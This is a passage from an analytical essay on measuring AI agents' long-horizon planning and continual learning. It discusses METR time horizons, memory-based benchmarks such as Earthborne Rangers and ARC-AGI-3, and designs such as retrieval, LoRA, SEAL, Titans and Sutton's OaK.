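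An agent that misunderstood its instructions in 16% of attempts, and otherwise had the same constant chance of failure, would produce the same two horizons. Repeating each task many times would distinguish between these explanations, because a model that lacks an ability fails certain tasks every time, while one that misreads instructions at random fails any given task only on some attempts.

Errors in measuring human time could also contribute. If some tasks listed as taking four hours really take half an hour, or vice versa, success will seem to depend less on task length than it does. The fitted curve will then be too flat, which makes the 80% horizon too short relative to the 50% horizon.

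Under the simple theory, making errors rarer lengthens every horizon by the same proportion. But if some tasks are out of reach for other reasons, reducing random errors lengthens the 50% horizon much more than the horizons at higher success rates. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon yet, but that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

Claude Mythos Preview came closer to the theory's prediction. Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, while the theory predicts 5.2 hours from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. In the version with some tasks out of reach, horizons of 4 and 16 hours would mean that the model can't do about 6% of tasks, compared with 16% for Opus 4.5. But 16 hours was a lower limit for Mythos's 50% horizon. If the real figure was 24 hours, the share of tasks it can't do would be about 12%.

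Training on a wider variety of tasks could reduce that share without any new ideas. The pattern therefore doesn't suggest a barrier at a particular length, though there could still be one at lengths METR has barely tested.

### What more running time adds

A final pass or fail doesn't show how an agent progressed during a task. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses scores recorded as agents worked on AutoLab and EdgeBench, two benchmarks in which an agent can keep improving its solution for hours. The 71 tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to formal mathematics, games and knowledge work. The analysis covers ten models, with four or five tested in each of ten task categories.

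The average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 at a checkpoint partway through each run to 44.9 at the end. The checkpoint was 40% of the way through on AutoLab and after four of the 12 hours on EdgeBench. The share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% in the first recorded interval to 48% in the last. This share fell in all ten categories, even when the researchers ignored gains of 0.1 points or less.

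In Zheng and colleagues' formula for this growth, each doubling of running time multiplies the odds of the score by a fixed amount. A score of 50 has odds of 1, and a score of 60 has odds of 1.5. If the overall averages are treated as one curve, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.2. At that rate, raising the average from 44.9 to 60 would take roughly ten times the full running time. The formula has a separate growth rate for each model in each category, and these rates differ widely.

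Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores in formal mathematics, but their scores diverged as the models kept working. Early success is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent will gain from more time.

An agent may stop improving because it has run out of ideas, or because it found most of the available improvements early. On AutoLab's system optimisation tasks, three of the four models had made 91–100% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of the budget. The fourth, GLM 5.2, had made only 71.5% by then, so it kept improving late partly because it had been slower earlier. A drop in the share of models still improving is therefore not, by itself, evidence that agents lose the ability to plan.

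The study compares models with one another, so we can't tell from it whether people would have kept improving. METR addressed this in July 2026 with what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The person is the better value only above that budget.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR called the figure very uncertain.

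Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, compared with an expected gain of about 4% from $10,000 of human work. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

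This is better evidence of a weakness in long, open-ended work than the share of models that made progress, because it includes a comparison with people. The agents were competitive on small budgets and fell behind on large ones. But the evidence comes from one contest that volunteers had already worked on for almost two years, and the contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The comparison was also changing quickly, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were from 2025 and the two models that made progress were from 2026.

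### What the length of a task leaves out

On METR's scale, a task that takes a person eight hours counts as eight hours whether it consists of hundreds of familiar steps, a search for one obscure fault, or a choice between designs whose flaws will appear only later. Only the last two clearly require exploring or planning ahead, so an agent could have a long horizon mainly because it is very good at familiar steps.

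People spend some of the measured time on things other than solving the problem. Witkin reports that METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In general, they spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection. When a model that learned this information in pretraining finishes a task, the hours a person would need to look it up still count toward the task's length.

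Familiarity with the project matters even more. METR's own engineers solved real problems from its code 5 to 18 times faster than the outside engineers it had hired. A "five-hour" task might therefore take someone who knows the project less than an hour. Witkin adds that paying people by the hour gave them a reason to work slowly, and that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty about how long people take.

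If METR overestimates how long every task takes people by the same factor, it overestimates the horizons by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change. METR relies on this when it defends the trend. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose the one-hour tasks really take an hour, but the 16-hour tasks take an expert only four. A model series that seemed to double its horizon four times, from one hour to 16, would have doubled it only twice, and the true doubling time would be twice as long. If Witkin is right, progress could be much slower than METR's graph suggests, but the horizon would still increase steadily.

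Models may also have seen some of the solutions, and an agent that remembers a solution isn't planning, however long the task would take a person. About 34% of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's suite have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task groups METR used and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public questions.

METR's original tasks were also easier than ordinary work in ways that matter for planning. Its researchers listed five differences themselves:

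- A program could score every task automatically, which limited how open-ended the tasks were.
- The agent didn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- It rarely had to use a limited resource sparingly.
- Few tasks punished a single mistake.
- The surroundings mostly stayed the same unless the agent changed them.

A kitchen renovation differs on all five. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 such factors, and no model in the original 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But it suggests that a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates the length of the messy projects the same model could finish.

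Poor work can also pass a test. METR's *Notes* summarises a finding about recent AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. People who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers have to consider how a change will affect the project later. The automatic tests don't measure these later effects, which are what make decisions over long timescales difficult.

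Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated. Naam argues that AI is far less successful at real work than on benchmarks, citing internal records from Google and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). METR had wide access to Anthropic's evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

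The horizon series also can't separate scaling from new ideas. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on scale, attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses instead of larger models. He offers no experiment that divides the gain between these causes, but his point is fair, since a change in any of them moves the same line on METR's graph. If he is right, longer horizons would partly support the weak reading of Russell's claim, in which progress comes from combining existing methods.

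Even so, the series is good evidence that current methods can complete many software tasks that take a person several hours, and some that take longer. Models couldn't do this in 2022. Witkin's criticisms apply much more strongly to the exact horizons and the doubling time than to the fact that newer models finish tasks older ones couldn't, though he thinks the graph is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion.

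A more informative experiment would use sets of tasks that take experts equally long but make different demands on an agent. One task could have a known procedure, another could require the agent to discover the procedure, and a third could delay feedback so that an early mistake had no visible effect until the last hour. If success rates were equally high on all three, task length would be a reasonable measure of long-term decision-making. If they fell sharply when feedback came late, the time horizon would mostly describe work in which an agent can keep checking whether its approach is working.

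## Experiments that measure whether AI improves from one task to the next

On an ordinary benchmark, a model starts each problem with no record of the earlier ones. Its score is an average over these separate attempts, so two models that are equally good at the start would get the same score even if only one of them could learn from experience.

Testing a model that keeps notes through a series of problems doesn't show whether it improves either, because the problems may vary in difficulty. *ContinualSkillBench*, for example, has five domains of 100 linked subtasks, which get progressively harder. An agent could learn a lot in such a series and still score lower at the end than at the beginning.

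Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system on the same problems with and without what it has retained from earlier ones. The gain on problem t is

g(t) = score with memory − score without memory

A hard problem lowers both scores, so the difference reflects only the effect of experience. To compare different kinds of task, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

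normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

A normalised gain of 100% means that memory raised the system's score to the maximum, and a negative gain means that memory lowered it.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions about an unfamiliar company database. Each question is worth up to 1 point, and the company renames the database's tables after question 5.

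| | Questions 1 to 5 | Questions 6 to 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, without memory | 0.8 each | 0.8 each | 0.8 |
| Strong model, with memory | 0.8 each | 0.8 each | 0.8 |
| Weaker model, without memory | 0.3 each | 0.3 each | 0.3 |
| Weaker model, with memory | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |

The strong model does better on every question, but its gain is zero. The weaker model has a normalised gain of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

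Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into stability and plasticity. Both terms here describe a system's results, not its weights. Stability is the gain from the first problem under each new set of conditions, when the system has only older experience to rely on. Plasticity is the gain from all the other problems. In the example, questions 1 and 6 contribute 0.1 of the total gain of 2.0, so stability is 1.4% and plasticity 27.1%. Even a perfect answer to question 6 would have raised stability only to 10%, because so few questions count towards it. A low stability figure can therefore simply mean that conditions rarely changed.

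### Practising a board game

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models learn from repeated play of Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. It's played mostly with text on cards, so weak vision is not much of a handicap. Models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times; a person needs two to four hours for each playthrough. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their games would count, so they were free to experiment in the others.

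The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives an experienced player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

The models kept making the basic mistake of chasing objectives before dealing with nearby threats. A player's deck of cards also serves as a health bar. Each point of "fatigue" removes a card, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player who acts at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, often because of this mistake. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

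Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models a strategy guide, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed guide later led to a larger gain.

Agents had already learned from their own notes in simpler settings. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent with frozen weights that practised elementary science tasks, such as growing a plant, in a virtual world. Its memory of earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new ones by 13 points. The flat scores of July 2026 therefore suggest only that models could not yet learn this difficult game from their notes.

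Later in July, Epoch introduced a measure similar to gain. It compares a model's better score from the last two games of a ten-game run with its better score when it gets only two games. At first the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher with ten games than with two, in one experimental setting. Other leading models gained two or three.

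The July headline was therefore out of date within about three months. Epoch observed that more capable models took better notes and learned more. This supports the view that ordinary progress in training will produce this ability, although the companies may also have changed their methods.

Between July and September, Epoch also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra games made little difference. Those trials began before Opus 5.5 was released, so newer models might benefit from longer practice. If they don't, these models can pick up a few lessons but can't keep building on them.

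Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch's best human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning the game normally requires. The ban is reasonable for a test of broad skill, but finding such a card through practice would itself be learning. Epoch now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person.

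Those people were 15 paid volunteers, two of whom dropped out. Epoch measured their learning by comparing their last two games with their first two. The volunteers knew the first two would not count, which could make their improvement look larger than it was, though Epoch saw nobody treat the early games as unimportant.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch hired, praised the game but thought the setup could be limiting how much the models learn. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure, in part, whether agents keep useful notes without being told to.

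### Learning the hidden pattern in a series of jobs

Asawa and colleagues covered a wider range of work, with six sequences of 12 to 120 problems. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can learn only from experience. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with cryptic names and inconsistent price formats. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works needs fewer queries, until a change halfway through makes some of its knowledge outdated. The other sequences involve fixing software, tracking radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival, playing poker against an opponent with fixed habits, and forecasting furniture sales.

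The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the entire history in the context window. Others have the model maintain a notepad, retrieve the ten most relevant memories (Mem0), or update a playbook after each problem (ACE). Claude Code, a programming harness, keeps one long conversation and shortens it when necessary.

| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
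| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Entire history | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Entire history | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

All 12 systems tested had a positive gain on average, so they learned from one problem to the next. But the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement.

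Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepads, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which has slightly different figures, Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9%. The margins of error are several points wide and don't account for any noise in the no-memory baseline, which the researchers ran only once.

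Results differed widely between tasks. In sales forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved about 75% of the available improvement. In poker, the notepad reduced the model's winnings over 120 hands from 317 to 115. In the survival studies, almost every system stayed close to zero with or without memory. Experts had judged the pattern in those studies learnable, but the researchers published no human scores, so it's unclear how much people would have learned in 20 problems.

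An agent can learn the wrong lesson by giving too much weight to its latest result. After a round that scored 0.945, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over four years, although the long-run trend hadn't changed.

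In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none newer than Opus 4.7. Given how much the board-game results changed between July and October, a 25% gain is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Controlling how tasks are related

A small gain can also mean there was little to learn from earlier tasks. Suppose good memory raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70%, but only on tasks related to an earlier one. If one task in ten is related, the overall rate rises to 43%. With 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by about five points, so the experiment could easily fail to detect the difference between good memory and none.

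Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentCL* to avoid this problem by controlling how the tasks in a stream are related. The streams cover coding, web research, and language and reasoning, and some tasks require an agent to combine lessons from earlier ones. To compare memory designs, they built MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

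The memory designs were hard to tell apart in streams assembled without such control, but they differed more clearly in controlled streams, especially in how well they helped agents learn new things. Gains were often small in the uncontrolled streams and on tasks held back from the stream, and memory sometimes made agents worse. Poor results on an uncontrolled stream are therefore weak evidence against a memory system. But real work also mixes related and unrelated jobs, so an agent has to recognise when an old lesson doesn't apply.

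### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning within a task. An agent plays an abstract, turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by acting. Each game has several levels, and what the agent learns in the early ones helps it in later ones. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

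When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

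With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
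|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes included a private shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for a change to one of a game's mechanisms. This looks like the kind of larger action Russell wanted machines to invent. But ARC Prize didn't test whether Astra would do worse without the shorthand, so the shorthand may have been only a convenient way to take notes.

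By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, so we can't tell from these figures alone how the models would do with only their own notes. Other recent models scored far lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of one-off puzzles, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on separate problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the rules of a new environment.

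### Is memory an engineering matter?

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so its extra 37 points came from better handling of context. Preserving old reasoning is an engineering change, not a new way to represent or learn. It also reduced the cost of the test at high effort, from about $41,000 with the Standard harness to about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. Once the model could keep its reasoning, the amount of effort made little difference. A likely explanation is that a model with only notes has to reconstruct its understanding of the game repeatedly.

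Outside developers have found something similar. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, a harness that keeps one growing conversation per game and can have a second program build and test a model of the rules. Its developers reported a score of 100% in July, before Astra's release. But they used the public games, which anyone can study in advance, and ARC Prize did not verify the score.

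Better context management is only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the comparison with Astra is approximate. Even so, Astra with only its own notes did much better than Sol with its reasoning preserved. Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score more than preserving the reasoning did. The replacement added about 55 points with notes alone and 62 with preserved reasoning, while preserving the reasoning added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

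With the Provider Adapter, the model also mostly doesn't have to decide which discoveries to write down. This works for a short game with fixed rules, but not for months of work, because the full record is too long for a context window. Astra's lower score with the Standard harness suggests that in September it was still not very good at choosing what to keep.

The board-game experiments also suggest that memory is not a solved engineering problem. In July, models showed no measurable learning even when Epoch let them use their own providers' compaction methods. More context did not always help. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the limit of its context window, but the earlier compaction lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. These differences are about as large as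 most of the learning gains Epoch later found, so a badly chosen compaction setting could hide learning.

### Hours of experience and fixed weights

Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers amount to 20 to 40 hours of human play. Some extended runs of ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) last more than 72 hours, but they measure improvement within a single task. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, but each day in its longer part has only 10 to 15 questions. None of these experiments comes close to the six months that Patel thinks many employees need to become useful.

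Longer experience would also have to be cumulative, with earlier lessons helping the agent learn later ones. A child uses addition to learn fractions, but in the database sequence, an agent that has learned the naming scheme has little left to learn until the scheme changes. Some newer tests come closer to cumulative learning. An agent in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has to pass each level to unlock the next, and the paper describes continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses. In *ContinualSkillBench*, working through the subtasks in order generally helped, though how much varied widely across models and domains.

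*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. It separately measures how earlier projects affect an agent's starting point, the solutions it explores and its final result. Separate measurements are useful because an agent might begin a new project with better code from an old one and still be no better at research.

Most of these experiments also leave the weights unchanged. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights, and Shu and colleagues compared only memory stored outside the model. Catastrophic forgetting can't occur when the weights don't change, so when memory made these systems worse, the cause was bad notes or bad use of the history. The experiments also can't test Sutton and Javed's claim that an agent has to keep changing its weights. To test it, researchers would have to give the same long series of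 tasks to two copies of a model, one that takes notes and one that also trains on its experience, and check both for lost abilities throughout.

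## Systems built to remember, keep learning or plan in larger steps

Leading AI products already retain some of what users tell them, but they store it outside the model's weights. When Claude seems to remember an earlier chat, Transformer explains, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. Other systems, mostly in research laboratories, keep updating their weights after training or plan at several levels. If any of these designs supplied an ability Russell thought was missing, its components would show how much that ability had depended on new ideas.

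### Summaries, notes and searches

Summarising older material lets an agent with a fixed-size context window work on a task of any length, but each summary may leave out something the agent will need.

Six months of office work involves about 12 million tokens of text and speech, by the earlier estimate. If an agent has a context window of 1 million tokens and condenses it to a 100,000-token summary each time it fills, it would have to summarise 13 times. If a detail from the first day has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 51% chance of surviving all 13. At 99% per summary, the chance is 88%. A capable model selects which details to keep, but it can't always predict in the first week which ones will matter in the fifth month.

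Notes in files don't wear away like this, because a file stays the same until somebody edits it. The agent still has to find the right note among thousands, and many products do this by retrieval:

1. A program cuts the stored documents into short passages.
2. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the network turns it into a list too, and the program ranks the passages by how closely their lists match it.
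4. The harness adds the best few passages to the context window.

A common measure of the match between two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The formula shows why an agent can miss a relevant lesson. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for deliveries and one for staff. In August, an agent searches its notes for help with a staffing problem, represented as (0.1, 0.9). A note about a payroll error, (0.2, 0.8), scores 0.99, while a note about a shipping delay in March, (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.22. The search returns the payroll note, even if the lesson from March, to arrange a backup before the busy season, would have solved the staffing problem. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands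 of numbers and capture much subtler similarities, but they still measure how alike two texts are, not whether one helps with the other.

Researchers at Meta introduced retrieval for language models in 2020, and ChatGPT and Gemini now use it when they search the web, according to Transformer. Retrieval usefully combined two existing technologies, and most later work on it, like most work on summaries, has been engineering.

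### Stored skills

*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on software agents in companies, objects that a retrieved passage may contain the right facts but not specify which tools the agent should use or what permissions it needs. The paper proposes storing skills instead. A skill is typically a file with a short description of when to use it, followed by instructions and sometimes code. The harness can keep only the descriptions in the context window and open a file when the agent needs it. With 200 skills of 5,000 tokens each and descriptions of 100 tokens, the descriptions take up 20,000 tokens, while the full files would take up 1 million. Anthropic has offered skills of this kind for Claude since October 2025.

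A skill file is much like an option in Sutton's sense, since it specifies when the agent should start, how it should proceed and what the finished result looks like. But if a person writes the file, that person has supplied the larger action, and Russell made the same complaint about the planners of 2019.

An agent can also write its own skills. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft without changing its weights. Voyager picked a goal a little beyond what it had done before, wrote a program to reach it, ran the program and used the error messages to correct it. Once GPT-4 judged that the program had worked, Voyager stored it in a skill library, where later programs could call it. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and its progress levelled off without the library.

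Voyager did learn cumulatively, on a small scale, by making larger actions out of smaller ones and reusing them. However, GPT-4 had already learned about Minecraft from the internet, including that an iron pickaxe was worth having and what it was made of. The researchers also supplied basic commands, so the agent never had to learn how to move.

Newer systems share what they learn. In *Forage V2* (2026), agents write lessons after finishing a job, and an independent evaluation checks them. The lessons are ordinary documents that people can read and correct, and one model can use lessons that another wrote. By contrast, it is hard to find and delete one bad lesson from a network's weights, and a new model doesn't inherit what an old one learned from its users.

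*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from shared lessons. The researchers asked language models to predict the results of neural-network training runs, then carried out the runs. The models also proposed general principles, and a program weighted each one by how well the results supported it. Weaker models predicted better with these principles, but the strongest model did not exceed its existing ceiling.

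That result suggests that the principles mostly passed on what the strongest model already knew. The subject may partly explain this, because a leading model's training data already covers a great deal about training neural networks, which left less to discover. In an unfamiliar board game, the best models of October 2026 did benefit from their own notes.

### Training again after release

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheapest common way to change a finished model. The developer freezes a table of weights, W, and trains two much thinner tables, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing B and A restores the original model exactly, so nothing it learned earlier is lost.

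Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models in this way through its Vertex AI platform. Part of the weights of a leading model in everyday use can therefore change after release, but only when a customer collects examples and starts a training run. Transformer compares the method to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, and says no reasonable number of them would turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

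Test-time training makes the adjustment automatic by training the model on the problem it has to solve. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT tried this in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. For each puzzle, their program made practice questions by setting aside each pair in turn and using the other pairs as examples. It made more by rotating and reflecting the grids, then trained a LoRA adapter on all of them. The adapted model then answered the real question.

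With test-time training, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its accuracy was up to six times that of models with only ordinary training on such puzzles. But the program trained a new adapter for each puzzle, so nothing the model learned from one puzzle helped with the next. Models with fixed weights have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, so high scores don't require test-time training.

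*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, a later version that Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the same idea to read long texts. The model trains some of its layers on a document as it reads. It can then stop attending to older passages, because its weights have absorbed some of their content. With 3 billion parameters, the model improved its next-token predictions on longer texts as much as a standard transformer did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse than the transformer at finding one exact detail in a long text, as one would expect if the weights store a compressed version.

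### Models that write their own lessons

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built in 2025, learns how to prepare its own training material. One test used short factual passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes out what follows from it.
2. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the model's text.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
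4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of text that led to better answers more likely.

The model had 7 billion parameters. It answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% when the training also included text it had written before any reinforcement learning. With text it wrote after reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for text by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model at the time. The small model had therefore learned to write study material about as useful to it as the stronger model's.

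SEAL didn't solve the problem of forgetting, because it got worse at earlier passages as the researchers taught it new ones. The method was also slow. Testing each piece of study material took 30 to 45 seconds, even though the passages were only about a paragraph long.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with forgetting more directly in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, from January 2026. Their method trains into the weights what a model learns from a worked example in its context window. The model attempts the task without seeing the example, and training moves its predictions towards those it would have made with the example in view. Because the model learns from text it produced itself, its weights change less than they would if it copied someone else's answers.

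In their experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method works only if the model can already make good use of an example in its context window, and its advantage over ordinary training on worked examples grew with model size. This suggests that some obstacles to learning by updating the weights may shrink as models improve at learning in context. But the model learned only a few skills, one after another, from prepared examples, which is very different from learning over months of work in which nobody points out what is worth learning.

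SEAL and self-distillation both count as new ideas under the rule for telling ideas from scaling, because they change how a model learns. They are modest ideas made from familiar parts, which is the kind of progress the weak reading of Russell's claim predicts. There is no public evidence that a leading deployed model updates itself in either way.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

*Transformer* describes the human brain as dividing learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes gradually. A standard language model has nothing like the hippocampus, so one set of weights has to do both jobs.

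Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model. The larger model's weights stay fixed during use, but the memory network keeps learning. At each step it tries to recall the information associated with the current input, and it changes more when its answer is further from correct. For example, if its only weight starts at 0 and should be 4, and each update halves the error, the weight moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Surprising material therefore changes the network a lot, while repeated material soon changes it very little. The weight also decays slightly at each step to make room for new information.

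The researchers tested Titans at sizes up to 760 million parameters and found that it could locate facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. Because the memory network has a fixed size, it needs far less working memory than a context window of that length, but it eventually has to overwrite old material or store it less precisely.

Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, extends this from two speeds to several. In their model, Hope, some blocks of layers update often and others rarely. A block that updates every 100,000 tokens combines evidence from 100 times as many tokens before each change as one that updates every 1,000. If the irrelevant variation in that evidence is random, a consistent pattern stands out ten times more clearly to the slower block, because the pattern grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the noise grows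 only with its square root. A fast block might pick up one customer's name, while a slow one might learn how customers generally phrase complaints.

Hope, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, averaged about 57% on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 52% for a standard transformer of the same size and just under 57% for Titans. The gain from adding more speeds was small. These scores show that the design doesn't harm ordinary language ability, but they are weak evidence about learning over long periods.

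Researchers proposed networks with fast and slow weights as early as the 1980s. Google's researchers later added a way to train such networks as language models, which counts as a new way of learning. No one outside the company knows whether it works in models a thousand times larger, and there is no public evidence that a released Gemini model uses it.

### OaK, an agent that sets its own subproblems

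The design that aims most directly at discovering larger actions is OaK, short for options and knowledge, which Richard Sutton presented at a reinforcement learning conference in 2025. The plan has five steps, as MIT CSAIL listed them in an announcement of one of his talks. In the case of Russell's robot that learns to stand up, they might go like this:

1. The robot creates a new feature, which is a measurement of some aspect of its situation, such as the height of its head.
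2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature large.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the subproblem. This is an option, and a person would call it standing up.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where standing up leads and what it costs.
5. It plans with that model, comparing standing up with its other options.

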